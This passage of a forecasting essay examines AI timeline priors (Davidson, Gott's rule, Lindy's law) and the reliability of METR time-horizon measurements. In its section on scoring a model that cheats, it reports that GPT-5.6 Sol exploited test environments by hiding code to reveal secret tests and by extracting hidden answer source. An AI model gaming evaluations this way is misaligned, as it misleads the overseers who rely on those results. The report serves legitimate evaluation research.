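When trials are defined by computation, each trial is a 1% increase in the most computation used to train a single AI system. Davidson starts from the amount of computation a dollar bought in 1956. By 2020, computation had become 10^11 times cheaper and OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3, so the largest amount used had grown by nearly 18 orders of magnitude. He expected it to grow by another three to six orders of magnitude by 2036, depending on whether the largest training run would cost $100 million or $100 billion.

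Davidson then needs to convert growth in computation into growth in research. An OpenAI analysis found that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given score on an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. The total stock of AI research roughly doubled in that time. Davidson therefore treats five doublings of computation as equivalent to one doubling of research, and gets a probability of 7% if spending is low and 13% if it is high.

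He averages this method with three others based on biology to get his central figure for computation, 15%. The first of the three gives even odds of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years, which he puts at 10^24 operations. The second gives even odds by 10^41 operations, an estimate of the computation performed by all nervous systems over the history of evolution. It counts no failures before training runs reached 10^21 operations, the equivalent of a brain running for two weeks, and GPT-3 used only about 300 times that amount. The third spreads 80% of its probability evenly over the factors of ten between 10^21 and 10^41. When each is averaged over low and high spending, the three methods give roughly 12%, 17% and 22%, respectively.

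These biological figures don't belong in the thought experiment, because Davidson's isolated forecaster has no estimates of the computation needed for AGI. Davidson concedes that using them departs somewhat from the spirit of the report. Without them, his answer for computation is about 10%.

### Weighing the rules against each other

Davidson gives years, research and computation an initial weight of 30% each, and gives the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible. He then updates these weights by Bayes' rule, so that each of the three loses weight if it made AGI by 2020 likely.

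Keeping the weights fixed would lead to contradictions. In his example, someone gives even odds to the hypotheses that a button never makes a sound and that each press has a 50% chance of making one. If she never changes those odds, she gives every press a 25% chance of making a sound, and so a 58% chance of at least one sound in three presses. But she also gives a 50% chance that the button will never make a sound, so the chance of at least one sound can't be more than 50%.

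Reworking the central case from his inputs, with $1 billion as the cost of the largest training run in 2036, gives approximately these figures:

| Rule | Initial weight | Weight after failure to 2020 | AGI by 2036 under this rule | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 33% | 4% | 1.4 |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 26% | 8% | 2.1 |
| Computation, by exchange rate with research | 5% | 4% | 9% | 0.4 |
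| Computation, by a human lifetime | 10% | 7% | 11% | 0.7 |
| Computation, by evolution | 15% | 18% | 16% | 2.9 |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 13% | 0% | 0 |

The contributions add up to about 7.5%, which Davidson reports as 8%. The evolution rule contributes nearly two fifths of that from an initial weight of 15%. It starts counting so late that hardly any failures count against it, so it gains weight, and it also gives the highest probability. For a reader who finds the estimate of evolution's computation too speculative to use, the total would be closer to 5% or 6%.

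The low estimate of 1% combines f = 1/1,000 with half a virtual success, no weight on computation and 20% on impossibility. The high estimate of 18% combines f = 1/100 with mostly late start dates and training runs of $100 billion. By 2100 the low, central and high figures are 5%, 20% and 35%. Davidson considers 1% and 18% reasonable bounds, but he attaches no probability to the range, so it isn't a credible interval. The range shows how much the estimate changes when several inputs push it in the same direction.

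### What reviewers and readers objected to

The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser reviewed the report and questioned its picture of research as a series of trials with a constant chance of success. Davidson responds with his step model and another in which AGI needs several independent breakthroughs, in any order. He keeps the chance of AGI within the first century at 25%. With two breakthroughs, the chance by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4%, and with a hundred it rises to 6.9%. It rises because early success becomes less likely, so more of the fixed 25% falls in later years.

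Like the step model, this model assumes that the forecaster doesn't know how many breakthroughs are missing. If she knew that three independent breakthroughs remained after 64 years of work on each, even Laplace's rule, which gives relatively high probabilities, would put the probability of achieving all three by 2036 at 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or under 1%.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Epoch AI's summary denies that there is any clear-cut first attempt at AGI, or that its chance of success could tell us anything about later attempts. An appendix to the report answers the first objection by dropping the trials and treating the formula as a direct statement of belief about how much time or effort AGI will take. With v = 1, that belief has a median of 1/f − 1 and a long tail, and it doesn't depend on what happened in 1957. The commenter still has a point about later attempts, because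 a single number fixes both the chance of success in the early years and the chance over centuries, and the two are linked only because the formula is convenient for modelling.

In another forum discussion, *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a commenter observes that the same prior should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality or a technology that extends life faster than people age. Davidson limits the number of transformative technologies per decade to keep such forecasts from adding up to something absurd. He also argues that for stranger goals, such as turning lead into gold, one should choose a lower f, an earlier start and a higher chance of impossibility. That is sensible, but it means that the method distinguishes AGI from alchemy only through the inputs chosen for each.

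The economist Robin Hanson begins his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) by criticizing the report's presentation. He writes that an ideal mathematical paper states its assumptions in the abstract and introduction, but that readers of less ideal papers have to dig for them. The version of the report that Davidson published three months later lists its main inputs in a table in the executive summary, although many of the choices behind them are in footnotes and appendices.

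The remaining reviewer, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, called the report the most serious attempt at the question he had seen, but said he wouldn't bet money on its conclusions. He would have preferred a weighted set of probabilities to a single one. He also suspected that the report left out relevant factors, such as a government turning against AI research or one country attacking another to stop it from getting AGI first. Davidson agreed that the report probably leaves out such unknowns and said readers should treat it as one perspective among several.

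### After six more years

If 2026 ends without AGI, the central calendar-year rule will have 70 failures behind it and ten years left:

10 / (300 + 70 + 10 − 1) = 10/379 ≈ 2.6%

Almost all of the fall from 4.2% comes from the shorter time remaining. The chance for the next year has fallen only from 1/364 to 1/370, and the chance for the next sixteen years is still 4.2%. Like Laplace's rule, the formula would give the same answer even if AI had made no progress since 2020.

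If growth has continued at 11%, the estimate from the rule based on researcher-years falls from 8% to 5%. Davidson calculated that five more years without AGI would lower his combined estimate from 8.0% to 4.6%, and a sixth would lower it to a little over 4%.

The report is meant to supply a prior, so he would not accept any of these estimates as a forecast for someone who follows the news. The reader then updates the prior on everything the isolated forecaster didn't know. His appendix lists some of that evidence and whether it should raise or lower the probability. For instance, the gap between current systems and AGI should lower the chance of AGI in the next few years, and surveys of experts should raise it for the coming decades.

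A chance of 2.6% is odds of about 1 to 37. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster would reach even odds of AGI by 2036 only if she thought the progress since 2020 was about 37 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by then as in one where it doesn't. If she thought it was ten times as likely, her probability of AGI by then would rise to 21%. It would be 37% if she had started from f = 1/100, and 9% if she had started from f = 1/1,000.

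So the defence holds up logically. But the factor of ten is now at least as important as f, and the framework doesn't help her choose it. The framework is also lopsided in practice. Davidson recommends a simple adjustment for readers who think AI is further away than the prior implies, which is to assume that AGI will not arrive before some later year and recalculate. He offers no comparable adjustment for readers who think AI has come closer than anyone in isolation would guess.

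Davidson says that such a prior is of little use when it leaves out reliable and informative evidence. His example is the number of transistors on a chip, which rose so steadily for so long that extending the trend was the better way to predict when it would pass a given level. A forecaster who wants to extend the trend in time horizons in the same way needs a reason to think it will last, since it is only a few years old.

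## Judging how long a trend will last from its age

A trend's age can be a reason to expect it to last. A trend that has run for seven years has had many chances to stop, so a forecaster who knows nothing else about it might expect it to continue for longer than one that began last month. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott turned this idea into a numerical rule in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993).

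Gott thought of the rule in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) reprints his account. Gott was an ordinary tourist with no reason to think he had come at a special time, so he treated his visit as a random moment in the Wall's history. That gave him a 50% chance of being in the middle half of it. If he was at the start of the middle half, eight years was a quarter of the Wall's life and 24 years remained; if he was at the end, eight years was three quarters of its life and two years and eight months remained. He told a friend there was a 50% chance that the Wall's remaining life would fall between those two figures. It came down 20 years later.

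The same reasoning works for any length of time. Something t years old will last at least m more years if the observer has arrived within the first t/(t+m) of its total life. If every moment of that life is equally likely, then

chance of lasting at least m more years = t/(t+m)

Gott usually gives a 95% range for how much longer something will last, from 1/39 of its present age to 39 times that age. He tested this on the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day *Nature* published his paper. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007), he counts 295 correct predictions and 17 wrong ones, with one still undecided. The success rate is almost exactly 95%, but the ranges are very wide. For a seven-year-old trend, the range is about two months to 273 more years.

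### Lindy's law as a formula

Lindy's law is the claim that the expected remaining life of something grows in proportion to its age. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it in 1982 after an anecdote about comedians' careers, as Ord (2023) recounts in *The Lindy Effect*. Its usual mathematical form is a Pareto distribution, which adds an exponent to Gott's rule:

chance of lasting at least m more years = (t/(t+m))^a

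When a is 1, this is Gott's rule, and the median remaining life equals the present age. The mean is infinite, because the distribution gives too much probability to very long lifespans. When a is 2, the mean remaining life equals the present age, but the median is only 0.41 times the age. Ord points out that the median and the mean can't both equal the age, so anyone who uses Lindy's law has to choose which one does.

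The version with a = 1 is also Sevilla and Erdil's time-invariant formula, which Laplace's rule of succession approaches as the trials get shorter. If each year contains k trials, Laplace's rule gives this chance of getting through m more years after t years:

(kt+1)/(kt+km+1) = (t + 1/k)/(t + m + 1/k)

As the number of trials per year, k, grows, 1/k approaches zero, and the probability that a trend t years old will last m more years approaches t/(t+m). A seven-year trend has an 80% chance of lasting two more years if each trial is a year, and a 78% chance if each trial is a month or less.

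Lindy's law also follows if the trend has a fixed but unknown chance of ending each day, because every year it survives is evidence that the chance is low. This derivation doesn't assume that the observer arrives at a random moment. Ord stresses that the trend's survival changes only the observer's estimate and doesn't make the trend sturdier.

The exponent is the number of virtual successes. A "success" here is the end of the trend, so the dispute over how many virtual successes to start with also applies to Lindy's law.

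### Seven years of AI progress

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander applies Lindy's law to AI. He is responding to people who dismiss forecasts of very capable AI by saying that every exponential eventually flattens into an S-curve. One of his targets is a flattening curve that a Wharton team fitted to METR's time horizons. He argues that someone who knows nothing about what drives a process should expect it to continue for about as long as it already has. Dating rapid AI progress from 2019, he expects it to last another seven years and puts the chance of it ending within two years at 22%.

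The arithmetic is right if a is 1, because 1 − 7/9 is 22%. But Alexander introduces the law as a claim about what happens "on average", and when a is 1, the average remaining life is infinite and seven years is the median. For the average to be seven years, a has to be 2. The chance that the trend ends within two years is then 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, and the median remaining life falls to 2.9 years.

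He admits that he doesn't know what assuming a Pareto distribution even means for AI. He also calls the choice of 2019 somewhat arbitrary, and it matters at least as much as the exponent:

| What has lasted | Age in mid-2026 | Ends within two years, a = 1 | Ends within two years, a = 2 | Median remaining life, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The faster growth that METR suggested began in 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 75% | 2 years |
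| Rapid progress since 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 40% | 7 years |
| No AGI since 1956 | 70 years | 3% | 5% | 70 years |

Alexander's wording favours the 2024 date if growth sped up then. He says the median time until a trend changes shape should be the time since its last change, and an acceleration is a change of shape. The evidence for that acceleration was only six data points, though, so a forecaster can't be sure whether to use 22% or 50%.

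Lindy's law estimates the chance that a trend will end, whether by slowing down or by speeding up, so neither figure is the chance of a plateau. The chance that progress slows within two years is lower than 22%, but the law can't be used to calculate how much lower.

### Which persistence to count

The last two rows of the table lead to very different forecasts of AGI. Counting the years without AGI gives a median arrival date of 2096, the same as the time-invariant rule. Counting the years of rapid progress since 2019 gives a median forecast that it will last seven more years. If time horizons keep doubling every seven months, as METR first estimated for the period since 2019, they would grow about 4,000-fold in that time, from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to about eleven years of full-time human work.

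These forecasts are compatible if horizons on METR's tasks can grow that far without AGI. They conflict for anyone who thinks some horizon would amount to AGI. Suppose a forecaster sets that horizon at 2,000 hours, or one working year. At seven months per doubling, models would reach it in November 2030, four and a half years after Alexander's essay. Counting from 2019, growth has a 61% chance of lasting that long (7/11.5), so AGI has at least a 61% chance of arriving by then. Counting the years without AGI from 1956, the chance of it arriving by then is 6% (4.5/74.5).

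She used the same formula correctly both times, but it doesn't determine whether she should count the years of progress or the years of failure, and that choice changes her answer by a factor of ten.

She can't solve the problem by using both. In *Against the Copernicans* (2007), the philosopher Brian Weatherson imagines two plays that opened at different times. They have been running together for exactly as long as the newer play has been open, so Gott's rule gives "both plays are running" the same chance of lasting as "the newer play is running". This implies that if the newer play is still open at some later date, the older one is certain to be open too, which is absurd.

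The absence of AGI can be treated as the older play and rapid progress as the newer one. Rapid progress has lasted seven years, all of them without AGI. Judged by age, then, rapid progress and rapid progress without AGI each have a 58% chance (7/12) of lasting another five years. Because these probabilities are equal, they leave no chance that AGI arrives while rapid progress continues.

Some commenters on Weatherson's post reply that the rule applies to each play but not to the pair. If the plays are independent, one should multiply their chances instead. For AI, multiplying 58% by 93% gives 54%, which leaves a 4% chance that progress continues for five years and AGI arrives during them. But independence would mean that rapid progress makes AGI no more likely, and hardly any forecaster believes that.

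In a comment on the same post, the economist John Quiggin says that Gott's principle is essentially a rediscovery of the principle of insufficient reason, an older name for the principle of indifference, and has the same defects. *Future prospects discussed* (Goodman 1994), a response to Gott in *Nature*, had already cited Keynes's treatise on probability. Forecasters who count different persistences disagree for much the same reason that people disagree about a cube when some apply indifference to its side length and others to its volume.

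Gott's rule also assumes that whatever has lasted will end. Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, object that he had no right to assume this about the human race. The assumption is safe for exponential growth, which can't go on forever. But applied to the absence of AGI, the assumption rules out the possibility that nobody ever builds AGI, to which Davidson gave an initial weight of 10%.

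### The random moment

The physicist Caves accepts Gott's rule for someone who finds a thing in progress and doesn't know its age. Such a person is equally likely to have found it at any point in its life. But she can't use the rule to predict how long it will last, because the formula requires its age.

Once a forecaster knows a trend's age, her estimate of how much longer it will last depends on her prior over its total duration. Learning that the trend has lasted seven years rules out every shorter duration and leaves the relative probabilities of the longer ones unchanged. Suppose she thought in 2019 that rapid AI progress was equally likely to last any length of time up to 20 years. After seven years, 13 possible years remain, so the chance that it ends within the next two is 2/13, or 15%. If her limit was 12 years, the chance is 2/5, or 40%. In both cases, the chance of an end within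 two years rises as the trend gets older, which is the opposite of what Lindy's law predicts.

Her answer matches Gott's rule only if her prior density for a total duration T was proportional to 1/T². Gott had defended his rule with a prior proportional to 1/T, which he multiplied by another 1/T because a longer life contains more moments at which he might have arrived, making any particular one less likely. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows that a random visitor is also more likely, in proportion to T, to find a long-lasting thing still in progress, which cancels Gott's extra factor of 1/T. He concludes that the 1/T² prior suits someone who can identify no time scale for the phenomenon, past or future, and that only such a person is justified in using the rule.

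Caves also tried to get Gott to bet on his rule. In 1999 Caves listed the 24 dogs that belonged to people in his department. For each of the six that were over ten years old, he offered to bet $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living that long. According to Glanz's *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything* (2000), Gott replied that his formula applied to all 24 dogs, that Caves had chosen the six unfairly, and that he didn't bet anyway. By the middle of 2008 all six had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

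Ord's paper shows that Gott was right about guesses pooled across all ages. If someone guesses, at every moment of every dog's life, that its remaining life equals its age, half of the guesses will be too high and half too low, however long dogs live. But nearly all the guesses about puppies will be too low, and nearly all those about old dogs too high. Gott's predictions about world leaders did well overall because they covered every leader in office, new or old. An AI forecaster has a single trend. She knows it is seven years old, but not whether that is young or old for a trend like this one, so she can't tell whether Gott's method is probably guessing too low or too high.

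### Trends with a natural lifespan

Lindy's law fails for dogs because dogs have a typical lifespan. Caves thinks most of Gott's examples also have a typical time scale, even if it is hard to put a number on it. A magazine's lifespan depends on the loyalty of a generation of readers, and a play's run depends on how quickly taste changes.

He suggests a way to include a time scale τ without giving up the idea that success breeds success. The chance per year that something of age T ends is

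(1/T) × (T/τ)^β

With β = 0 this is Gott's rule, and with β = 1 the chance is constant, so age makes no difference. Suppose, for illustration, that τ is five years for AI progress, perhaps because investors can keep increasing their spending for about that long. Then a seven-year trend has these prospects:

| β | Ends within two years | Lasts at least seven more years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Gott's rule) | 22% | 50% |
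| 0.5 | 27% | 38% |
| 1 (constant chance) | 33% | 25% |

With this value of τ, the time scale changes Alexander's two-year figure only moderately. It has a larger effect on the seven-year forecast, which is the one in which horizons pass most thresholds.

Growth could also be more fragile than any row of this table implies. Ord shows that something like Lindy's law can hold even if the chance of ending rises with age, as long as it rises no faster than a power of time and its scale is unknown. The effect disappears if the chance rises exponentially, as the chance of dying does in later life. If each further step in AI takes several times as much computation as the last, the cost of continuing grows exponentially, and so might the chance that companies run out of money or electricity.

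Alexander writes that forecasters who study the inputs to AI progress think companies can keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years, mainly by building more data centres. That estimate is a time scale, so by Caves's standard, a forecaster who believes it shouldn't use Gott's rule at all. Alexander offers Lindy's law to readers who don't believe the estimate.

### Choosing a trend because it is striking

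Gott says he wouldn't use his formula at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last. The guests are there because the marriage is beginning, so they aren't observing it at a random moment.

People ask how long AI progress will continue because it has been fast, so they aren't asking at a random point in the trend's life, as Gott's rule requires. The rule will underestimate the remaining time if trends attract this much attention early, and overestimate it if they do so only near the peak. A forecaster who starts from a prior over how long trends last, as Caves recommends, partly avoids this problem. If she would have noticed any trend that lasted seven years, noticing this one gives her no information beyond its age.

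Judging how long a trend will last from its age is unreliable if people noticed the trend because it was steep. Some of a steep trend's recent results will be high by luck, so the next ones will tend to look slower even if the underlying rate hasn't changed. This applies especially when someone chooses the trend's start date after seeing the data. If they date the current trend from 2024 because the points after it look steeper, they have chosen that date partly because of noise. The choice of which series to study is biased in a similar way, because people rarely ask how much longer a measure will rise if it stopped rising years ago.

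### A default for people without a model

Alexander offers Lindy's law only as a default for people who treat AI as a black box. He would rather have a model of how progress happens. He asks anyone who claims that AI will never reach some alarming level to present their own model, including data centre growth and algorithmic improvement, and to say where existing models go wrong. If they have no model, he asks them to explain why they don't expect the trend to continue for about as long as it already has.

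Expecting a trend to last about as long as it already has is a good reply to someone who says only that exponentials must end. The end could be two years away or twenty, and a person who expects it within months needs a reason. It is a weaker reply to someone who points out that nobody has built AGI in 70 years and expects 70 more, because that person is applying the same rule to the absence of AGI. Alexander could answer that the recent years are more informative because AI systems have changed so much. He would probably be right, but he would then be relying on knowledge of AI systems as well as the trend's age.

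In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, Monton and Kierland defend the more modest claim that, in many circumstances, greater age makes a longer future more likely. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds two erupting, one that started a few minutes ago and one that has been erupting for years. She should expect the second to continue for longer. The philosopher Elliott Sober has argued that a person without data should get some before making any prediction. Monton and Kierland answer that data can be hard to obtain, and that people may still need an estimate in the meantime.

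Gott agrees that data should take precedence where they exist. In May 1993, when Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, Gott's rule gave a 95% range of 3 to 4,953 more days. Data on earlier presidents' terms narrowed the range to 72 to 4,295 days, and adding the constitutional limit and the odds of re-election, death and resignation narrowed it to 226 to 2,796. Clinton served 2,795 more days. AI forecasters have no earlier AI booms of this scale to count, but they do have records of how long growth lasted in other technologies.

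## How certain each data point is

Lindy's law requires only the date when a trend began, but a forecaster who wants to extend the trend also needs its data points. Each time horizon on METR's chart is an estimate that could easily be off by a factor of two. Some errors of that size hardly affect a long-range forecast, while others grow with every year the forecast covers.

### From test runs to a time horizon

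To test a new model, METR sets it up with a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. METR adjusts the scaffold using a small set of practice tasks, then runs the model on the main suite of about 230 tasks, usually six to eight times each. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and human reviewers decide how to score those runs. The process takes at least one or two weeks.

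Each run ends in a pass or a fail. METR assumes that the chance of a pass depends on t, the time the task takes a person:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the model's actual results most probable. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR gives each task less weight the larger its family is, so that large families don't dominate.

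The same two numbers determine the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. Its predicted chance of success on that curve is 98% for a one-minute task, 81% for a one-hour task and 37% for a 30-hour task.

The 80% horizon is not separate evidence from the 50% horizon, because both come from the same curve. According to a METR note from January 2026, a model can even lower its 80% horizon by doing better on very hard tasks, since this flattens the curve. The note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, which is more than the whole suite contains.

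METR calculates its confidence intervals by resampling its own data, a method called bootstrapping. It draws task families at random, with replacement, so some come up more than once and others not at all. It then does the same for the tasks within each family and the attempts at each task, and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. METR draws whole families because a model that fails one task in a family will often fail the others too.

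For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Most of that width comes from the choice of tasks, which often shifts results by a factor of two in either direction. The upper end is especially far from the estimate because the suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so there is little data on where the strongest models start to fail.

### How much the method matters

The bootstrap varies the data but always fits the same kind of curve to the same human times. In March 2026, METR published a note on the effects of changing the kind of curve and the human times too. The note followed the discovery that METR's fitting had mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which made the curves too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

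The note gives the most detail on Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model at the time and so the one most sensitive to the method:

| Method | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard model | 12.0 hours |
| Treating every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| One slope β for all models | about 8 hours |
| Correcting for errors in the human times | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
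| Private tasks only, correcting for errors in the human times | 5.3 hours |

If Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every short task, its 50% horizon would fall by a quarter, even though its performance would be better, while its 80% horizon would nearly double, to over two hours. This is because a steep logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, perhaps 99.9%, which makes failures on them extremely improbable. Models occasionally fail such tasks anyway, so the fitted curve is shallower and falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the fitted curve would be steeper.

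METR tried eleven alternatives to its standard curve, some of them less sensitive to unexpected failures. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR also tested how well each method predicted a model's results on a family of tasks left out of the fit. The version with one slope for all models predicted best, and it gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about eight hours.

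The human times are also uncertain. METR compared people who had done the same task and found that 80% of individual times lay within about a factor of three of the task's true length. Where nobody had completed a task, researchers estimated its length, and 80% of such estimates lay within a factor of four.

These errors can make a strong model look better than it is, because the tasks with the longest recorded times will include some whose times are too long by chance, and the model gets too much credit for passing them. To estimate the size of this effect, METR added more random error to the times, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to times without error. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%. The method is rough, and METR can't rule out corrections anywhere from zero to 60% for the strongest models.

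About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. Leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5 to 10%, but it lowers Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of that drop comes from the suite's five RE-Bench tasks, which are machine-learning research problems. Claude Opus 4.6 solved one of them on every attempt, while Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate. If so, the difference depends on which tasks METR happened to include, and five tasks moved the estimate by several hours.

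Most of the alternatives stay within the published interval, but nearly all of them lower the 50% horizon. A reader might expect the opposite from the interval alone, because it extends much further above 12 hours than below. About eight hours is a better single estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 than 12.

### Scoring a model that cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

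The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

None of these rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the run as a failure may underrate the model. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving such runs out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

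METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, partly from benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and partly from the long-term trend. A value of 11.3 hours would suggest that growth had stopped since Claude Opus 4.6 four months earlier, and 270 hours would mean growth by a factor of more than 22. Relying partly on the trend is a sensible way to judge the model, but a value chosen that way can't also be used as evidence that the trend continued.

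### When the tasks change

A forecaster can also mistake a change in the test for a change in the models. METR's January 2026 task suite raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, and that the new suite is better overall.

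METR also changed its testing software. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes with the new software, while o3's fell from 94 to 78 minutes. Two of the five models that METR compared had significantly higher success rates with the old software. METR nevertheless attributes most of the overall changes to the new tasks and to chance, and only a small share to the software.

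Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried to convert horizons from one suite to the other. He fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons of seven models with results on both. The line would have a slope of 1 if the new suite multiplied every horizon by the same factor. The fitted slope was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so when horizons double on the old suite, they grow by a factor of 2.3 on the new one. A doubling time of 165 days on the old suite becomes 137 days on the new one, close to METR's 131.

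Joining old values to new ones without a conversion, as METR's trend from 2019 does, may therefore give the wrong growth rate. But seven models aren't enough for a reliable conversion, and the interval only just excludes a slope of 1. Costa calculates that it would take about 31 models to reliably detect a 10% departure from that slope, assuming similar noise and spread. His method also treats the old horizons as exact, although their intervals are very wide.

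Costa mainly aimed to audit the public evidence available to forecasters up to 12 August 2026. He had hoped to relate AI systems' abilities to the computation used to train them, but only seven of his 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a time horizon. Developers of closed models often don't disclose their training compute, and he had no estimate for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those released in 2026. None of his 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, had a time horizon, partly because he used only METR's newer suite. METR had measured several open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, on the old one. Nobody could reliably relate compute to time horizons using seven systems that were not meant to be a representative sample.

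METR produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record, or 73%. METR's results share tasks, scoring rules and fitting methods, so they aren't independent. The 73% is probably somewhat inflated. METR has exactly two results for each of the 26 models with a horizon, which suggests that Costa counted the 50% and 80% horizons separately. Counting each model once would lower METR's share to 58%. Costa's audit is also a single-author preprint, and he selected the systems partly because they had the records his analysis needed, so his percentages may not hold for AI research in general.

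The November 2026 suite from Kinniment and colleagues changes the tasks again, and some of them now depend on human judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. A forecaster needs another conversion to compare results on such tasks with earlier time horizons.

### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to depend less on any single test. The research group Epoch AI calculates it by combining scores from dozens of benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

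score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope α_b is low if the benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, and high if its questions are similarly difficult.

The method can compare models that were never given the same test. GPT-2 would score zero on research-level mathematics problems, and a recent model would get nearly everything right on an early language test, so neither test alone can measure the gap between the two models. But models of intermediate ability have been given both kinds of test, and their scores show how much harder one is than the other. Ho and colleagues fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

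Their formula has the same form as METR's, with C in place of log h and D in place of log t. METR gets a task's difficulty from the time people need, while Ho and colleagues infer it from AI scores alone, so their index has no natural unit. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling all of them and halving every α. Ho and colleagues set the scale by convention, giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch rescales the published index to make it easier to interpret.

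Shifting or stretching the scale this way does no harm, because steady progress still looks steady. Other changes can make steady progress look exponential. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gain 0.55 units a year, roughly along a straight line. If we define X = e^C and replace C with log X in the formula, it predicts exactly the same scores, so the benchmark scores don't determine which scale is right. But X grows by 73% a year, and a straight line through its recent values would lead to a much lower forecast than a straight line through C.

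Costa had the same problem when he compared six models' scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope between the two tests was about 1 when he used the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, 1.3 with percentages, and 2 with the logarithm of the percentages.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has a proper unit, in the sense that a degree Celsius is always the same increase in heat. If he is right, a statement like "progress has doubled in speed" applies only to a particular index. One example is METR's estimate for Anthropic, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on a benchmark index that Anthropic itself uses. The interval doesn't account for the possibility that another equally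 good scale would give a different ratio.

Forecasters can avoid much of this difficulty by predicting something with a unit of its own, such as the score on a named test or the length of a task in human hours. Ho and colleagues found that a model's time horizon in minutes is roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58), which accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. A gain in C of 0.55 units a year therefore means horizons grow 7.6-fold a year, or double about every four months. But this conversion uses METR's data, so errors in that data also affect the result.

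The choice of benchmarks in the index also affects the result. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the weight without any model answering a new question. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. A single number also hides differences in what models are good at. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images.

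### Level and slope

Suppose a time horizon is now h₀ and doubles every d days. After T days, it will be

h(T) = h₀ × 2^(T/d)

If h₀ is too high by a factor of k, every later value is too high by the same factor. The forecast date for any threshold is then too early by d × log₂ k days, however far away the threshold is. With a doubling time of d = 131 days, doubling h₀ moves the forecast date 131 days earlier.

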